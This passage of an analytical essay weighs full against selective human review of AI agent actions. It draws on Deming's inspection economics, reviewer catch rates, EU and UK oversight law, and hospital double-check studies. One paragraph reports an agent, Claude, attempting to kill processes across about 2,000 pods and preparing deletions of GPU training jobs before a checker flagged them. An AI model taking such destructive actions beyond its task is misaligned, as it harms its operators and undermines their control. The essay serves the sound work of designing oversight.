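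One contributor to the forum thread proposed inspecting everything three times. If each round finds 80% of the remaining defects, fewer than 1 in 100 survive. This works only if the rounds are independent. The statistician W. Edwards Deming told of a printing firm that had every proof read 11 times and still had many errors, because each reader relied on the other ten.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

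Deming is the person most often quoted against mass inspection. The third of his principles for managers begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", as worded in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. In a quotation collected by the Deming Institute, he calls inspection to improve quality "too late, ineffective, costly". But he also gave a rule under which a factory should sometimes inspect every part.

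SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule. Inspecting a part costs k₁. Not inspecting it costs *p* × k₂ on average, where *p* is the share of defective parts and k₂ is the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. So the factory should inspect every part if *p* is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below.

In one example, a television maker tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1 in 100 were bad. Only about 1.5 in 10,000 were, so the testing wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost 25 cents, and correcting an error later cost $500. The store should have checked every transaction, because 1 in 1,000 had an error, twice the break-even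 share of 1 in 2,000.

Agents look more like the department store. If a review costs $1 of someone's time and a harmful action costs $10,000 to put right, the break-even base rate is 1 in 10,000. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 actions is well above that. The rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of them, the break-even rate rises to k₁/(c × k₂). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, that is 1 in 1,360, so reviewing this agent's every action would still just about pay for itself.

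That favours full review, but only over no review at all. The rule treats the parts as one uniform stream. If a team can separate actions that are harmful one time in 100 from those that are harmful one time in 100,000, applying the rule to each group means reviewing all of the first and none of the second, which is selective review.

Two other assumptions fit agents badly. Deming supposed that a final test catches every product with a bad part before it leaves the factory, so a missed part costs only a known repair. When an agent publishes a password, no final test catches the mistake first. The rule also needs a stable defect rate, and a new model or a new kind of attack can suddenly change an agent's rate. For parts whose quality varied unpredictably, Deming recommended a compromise by Joyce Orsini. If a repair costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory tests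 200 parts and checks the rest of the batch if even one is bad. SPC for Excel adds that even when the rule says not to inspect, the factory should keep testing enough parts to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Random audits would provide the same check on an agent.

Ending full inspection was also harder than the slogan suggests. In 1985, Papadakis, who worked in industrial quality control, analysed several factory cases in which Deming's rule called for inspecting everything, and doing so had saved money. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases that hadn't happened after a long time. Baudin (2017) describes the later practice of accepting established items from trusted suppliers without inspection, while checking every unit of new items and of items from suppliers not yet trusted. By that standard, a newly deployed agent would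 start with full review, which would end once the agent had proved reliable.

### From a fault to its cause

Deming wanted less inspection because factories were sorting out bad products when they could have stopped making them. In *Inspection is too late*, Hunter considers inspection data useful for spotting when a process has gone wrong and judging whether a fix has worked. Someone with 36 seconds per action can do little more than approve or reject it, while an auditor with 20 minutes can find out why the agent proposed the action and why the checker allowed it.

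The distribution of faults determines which causes to look for. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) distinguishes special causes, which affect one worker or machine, from common causes, which affect everyone. In one example with 20 workers, about 2% of each worker's items were defective, and the differences between workers were no larger than chance would produce. Only management could reduce the defect rate further, by changing the materials, the machines or the conditions.

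The same test works for agents. If 20 teams each audit 300 actions and the true fault rate is 2% everywhere, a typical team will find 6 faults, but chance alone will give some teams 2 and others 10. Rewriting the rules for the team with 10 would be reacting to noise. If all the teams have similar fault rates, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the model or the information the checker receives. Comparing teams also requires the number of actions each one audited. Deming describes a plant that recorded how many defective items each worker had made but not how many items in total, and an incident log with no count of actions has the same flaw.

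A change in the failure rate can also come from the auditors. Deming wrote in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that, too often, whether an item passes depends more on the inspection than on the production. An audit record should therefore include who judged each action and when, so that people don't mistake a stricter auditor for a worse agent.

There is decent evidence that tracing misses to their causes can help. In the tests by Anthropic and by Yang and colleagues, checkers missed less once they were given the information they had lacked. But these were deliberate tests, so the results don't show that random audits are a good way to find causes. Deming reports an industrial case in which an inspector's best workload was only 60 items a day, then trebled after changes to supervision and physical conditions. This is one consultant's account,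 with no comparison group. Somewhat better evidence supports giving people feedback, since the programmers who saw how they had done on earlier tasks later resolved more silent defects.

Unpredictability is the benefit of sampling that carries over least clearly to AI agents. People who don't know which of their decisions someone will recheck have a reason to take care over all of them. Velaction's *100% Inspection* advises rechecking only items that inspectors signed off before the second inspector arrived, so that they can't adjust their work. That keeps the measurement accurate, but it isn't evidence that surprise makes people more careful. An agent has no reason to change its behaviour because of an audit it never learns about. Its behaviour will change only if developers use the findings to retrain it, rewrite its instructions or restrict what it can do.

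### Harm that an audit finds too late

An audit after the fact comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, and it may not find the problem soon. If a team audits a random 3% of actions and an agent leaks a secret once a week, it will take an average of 33 leaks, or almost eight months, for one to land in the sample.

A team could hold each sampled action until the auditor finishes reviewing it. That would prevent some harm as well as measure it, but it would leave the agent idle for 20 minutes at unpredictable times. The other 97% of actions would still run without an audit.

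## When a person should still review every action

Some harm can't be undone, and checkers and audits will miss some of it or catch it too late, so a person should approve certain actions every time. Human review of the agent's work as a whole can still be selective. For example, a company can require a person to approve every payment and leave file edits to a checker.

### Conditions that favour full review

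Full review works only when there are few actions. A reviewer with two hours a day who needs ten minutes to check an action properly can review 12 a day. Any more have to wait or take time from the others.

Reviewing every action also makes more sense when harmful actions are common, because a selector can then add less. A perfect selector would send the reviewer only harmful actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, that makes harm 1,000 times as common in what the reviewer sees, but if 4 in 10 are harmful, only 2.5 times as common. Yan's errands were close to the 4-in-10 case, and with only 18 prompts to answer, people who saw everything did no worse than people who saw a selection.

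It also matters whether anyone can undo the action, since only review beforehand can prevent irreversible harm.

The case for full review is stronger when no way of choosing which actions to review does better than chance. This is often true of a new agent or a new kind of work, because nobody has records of what tends to go wrong. Skipping actions then reduces coverage and usually gains nothing, unless the reviewers are too overloaded to read properly.

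Finally, the reviewer has to be able to recognise a fault quickly. Comparing a payment with an invoice takes seconds, so checking every payment takes little effort, but working out what a 300-line script does takes far longer.

Irreversibility alone isn't a good enough reason to have a person review every action, although people often treat it as one. It makes a missed problem more harmful, but it doesn't help the reviewer catch the problem. If the approval prompt doesn't show whether a script leaks a password, a sandbox will protect better than a person's approval, however serious the leak would be.

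### Production changes, payments and routine commands

The three cases below differ on nearly every condition. The volumes are invented but plausible.

| | Changes to production systems | Payments | A coding agent's routine commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 12 | 30 invoices, or 20,000 refunds | 400 |
| Base rate | Fairly high | Low | Very low |
| Can someone undo the harm? | Often not | Rarely, once the money has gone | Usually |
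| Is there a good selector? | Not for unusual changes | Yes, for new payees and large sums | Yes, a sandbox and a checker |
| How quickly can a reviewer recognise a fault? | In minutes, with expertise | In seconds, beside the invoice | Often not from the command alone |
| Better arrangement | Full review | Full review of invoices, selective review of refunds | Selective review |

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live servers and databases that customers depend on, even though its checker stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. This is reasonable because an engineer who knows the system has information that neither the checker nor the testers had. But Anthropic hasn't published a test of such engineers, so the advice is based on judgement.

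Reviewing every change can save more money than it costs. If each review takes 15 minutes and costs $25, twelve reviews a day take three hours. If 1 change in 100 would cause a $20,000 outage and the reviewer stops 70% of those, each review prevents an average of $140 in damage. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, each review would still prevent about $27, slightly more than its cost.

The engineer's review shouldn't replace the checker, though. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together on a cluster) and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The checker flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer who switches to manual mode for a whole session loses that protection. An ask rule for production commands would send those to the engineer for review and keep the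 checker on for the rest.

Whether a person should review every payment depends on the volume. Someone who spends two minutes on each of 30 invoices a day needs an hour. At the same pace, 20,000 refunds a day would take about 667 hours, or more than 80 people working full shifts. A retailer with that many refunds would do better to cap what the agent can refund in a day, send unusual refunds to a person, and audit a random sample of the rest. Even a person who reviews every invoice can still miss a forged one with the fraudster's bank details, because the payment matches the invoice, so someone also needs to phone the supplier to confirm any change of bank details.

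A coding agent's routine commands meet almost none of the conditions. At ten seconds each, a review costs about 28 cents of a developer's time. If 1 command in 10,000 does $500 of damage and the developer catches 13.6% of those commands, each review prevents less than a cent of damage on average. Many developers have already stopped reviewing every command. By June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed programs such as Python, and Anthropic considers those rules equivalent in practice.

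### What approval does besides catching mistakes

Approval has other purposes, and some of them don't depend on how many harmful actions the reviewer stops.

One reason for a person to review every action is that some actions require their consent, such as spending their money or sharing their medical records. No checker can give that consent for them, however accurate it is. But a click is real consent only if the person understands what they are agreeing to, so review loses most of its value here if they rubber-stamp requests. People can also consent in advance, for example by setting a £200 budget for a trip, which works well only if they can foresee what the agent will do.

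Anthropic designed the checker in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more deliberate effort than pressing "yes" after many similar prompts.

Approval also records who is responsible. The log contains the same name whether the person reviewed the action carefully or rubber-stamped it. That record is useful if the person had a fair chance to refuse, but unfair otherwise. It also doesn't necessarily relieve the company of responsibility. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports a warning from the UK regulator that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

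Prompts also slow the agent down, even when the person approves them without checking. If an agent needed a separate approval to stop each of 2,000 processes, a person clicking every 1.5 seconds would take 50 minutes, long enough for a colleague to notice that something was wrong. However, a single command can stop all 2,000, and it would need only one approval. A limit on how many processes the agent may stop per minute would be more reliable and wouldn't need anyone to click.

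The last purpose is to keep the power to stop the agent. An agent that waits for approval does nothing further if the person walks away, so in that sense even someone who approves actions carelessly can still stop it. But Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe its actions, and have meaningful control over it. A pause button is little help to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Keeping the power to stop an agent also doesn't require approving each action, because a stop control works just as well on an agent that runs freely, provided that the agent can't disable it.

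Approving actions without examining them still slows the agent and records who approved them, but it provides little real consent or informed control. A system can delay actions and let a person stop them without requiring full review. Consent is the strongest of these reasons for asking a person, but it applies only to actions that person has a right to decide.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can absorb the blame when automated systems fail, protecting the technology much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had contributed to the operators'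 confusion.

Passi and Singh extend the argument to AI agents. A company can name an employee as the overseer while the developer, the vendor and the default settings determine what the agent does and what the employee can see. If the agent then deletes a database, the log will contain the employee's approval. Passi and Singh describe such overseers as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". Their evidence, fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, shows how hard oversight is but not how often employers blame the overseer.

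Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with democratic review before adoption.

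Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of human oversight, but they see it as a reason to improve oversight. They want developers and employers to support reviewers better, since agents will keep making mistakes that nobody anticipated. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will soon make oversight unnecessary. This is a fair reply to anyone who would remove people altogether, but a weaker one to Green, who asks for evidence that a particular arrangement works, because most of the improvements they propose haven't been tested on agents.

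A named person should answer for what an agent does, because otherwise everyone may blame the machine, but that person needn't be the one who approves each action. A manager who chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how much time reviewers would get had more control over the outcome than a reviewer with seven seconds per prompt. Passi and Singh similarly want builders and employers to share responsibility, and want organisations to decide beforehand who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand an investigation.

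Planting errors is a practical way to meet part of Green's demand. If an organisation's reviewers stop only 15% of dangerous commands in its own test, it can't honestly call their approval an effective safeguard, and it has little excuse for blaming the reviewer who approves the next dangerous command.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

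None of this requires a person to approve every action. A developer could comply with a mixture of monitoring, approval at important points and a stop button, if that suited the risk. A system that required approval hundreds of times a day might comply less well, if the volume left people unable to monitor it properly.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify every match before an organisation acts on it. This is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The recital also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

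The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large gap, because a wrong match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

Article 14 isn't in force yet. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, and the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

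| High-risk systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

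Without the delay, the rules would have applied to the first group from 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

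### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Data protection law comes closer to requiring full review, but only for decisions about people. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

The UK relaxed its version of the rules on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The rules cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or a benefit.

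Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision counts as solely automated unless a reviewer assesses it before it takes effect, considers the relevant data, understands the system's logic and limits, and has the authority to change the outcome. The ICO wants reviewers to do this for *every* decision about a person, and states that occasional spot checks aren't enough. If a lender's software makes 2,000 decisions a day and staff carefully check a random 100, the other 1,900 are still solely automated, even though a random audit may be the best way to measure the software's errors.

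These rules don't create a general duty to review everything. The lender may leave the 1,900 decisions automated if it follows the restrictions and provides the required safeguards. It needs full review only if it wants all 2,000 to count as human decisions. The rules also don't apply to most of what a coding agent does, such as editing 200 files, because they cover decisions about people, such as rejecting 200 job applicants.

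Rubber-stamping fails the test because the ICO requires involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". The privacy group EPIC warned the regulator that companies could still evade the rules by having someone press a button while the software made all the meaningful decisions. The ICO's written criteria address this, but enforcing them requires finding out what reviewers actually do, which a log of approvals can't show. The guidance may also change, because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

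### Double checks that aren't independent

An organisation that needs full review can strengthen it by adding a second reviewer, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for consequential actions. If two people each stop 60% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, together they stop 84% (1 − 0.4²). Two reviewers as weak as Anthropic's testers would stop only about 25%.

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and their experience shows how easily a second check stops being independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did an independent one for only 36, or 1%. For another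 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

For these doses, double-checking made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds were 29% lower, with a plausible range of 5% to 46% lower. These nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to check, but they may also have been more careful to begin with. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

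The results were more encouraging in a randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018), who planted two errors in a simulated emergency and assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking. Double checking raised detection of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. With so few pairs, the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and nurses in a simulation may check more thoroughly than they would on a busy ward.

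For agents, these results suggest giving the second reviewer the user's request and the proposed action, but not the first reviewer's verdict. The reviewers should also have different knowledge where possible, because two developers who read only the command will both miss what its script does.

### Shifts, batches and written reasons

Breaks help people who watch for rare signals, but shortening shifts can increase errors if it leaves each person with more to do. In a 2004 trial by Landrigan and colleagues, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule with shorter shifts. In the group's 2020 trial, doctors in children's intensive care made 53% more serious errors on the shorter shifts. They were also looking after more patients each, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the increase disappeared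 once the researchers adjusted for that. These doctors were treating patients, not approving an agent's actions, so the percentages don't carry over to reviewers, though the warning about workload probably does.

The evidence for smaller batches is indirect. Reviewers in Fregnan's study found one planted defect much less often when its file came last, which suggests that shorter lists would help. But Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that the reviewer can judge a complete piece of work, though they give no effect size for this or their other scheduling proposals. Splitting an agent's task into single commands can also hide what the commands do together. A sensible batch is therefore one complete change, small enough to read in one sitting.

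Requiring a written reason may be an easy way to prevent reflexive approval, but it can also become a formality. Some evidence supports the underlying principle of accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, the analysts in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues mostly justified their choices with the agent's own arguments. A reviewer who has to write a reason for every command will soon paste in the same stock phrase each time.

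A prediction would be harder to fake. Before approving a deletion, the reviewer could write down which files the command will remove and roughly how many, without seeing the agent's summary. The harness could compare this with the result of a trial run and hold the command if the two differ. Nobody appears to have tested this on people who supervise agents, and it would take too long for routine commands. For a dozen production changes a day, it would add only a few minutes, and the team could learn from each wrong prediction what its reviewers had misunderstood.
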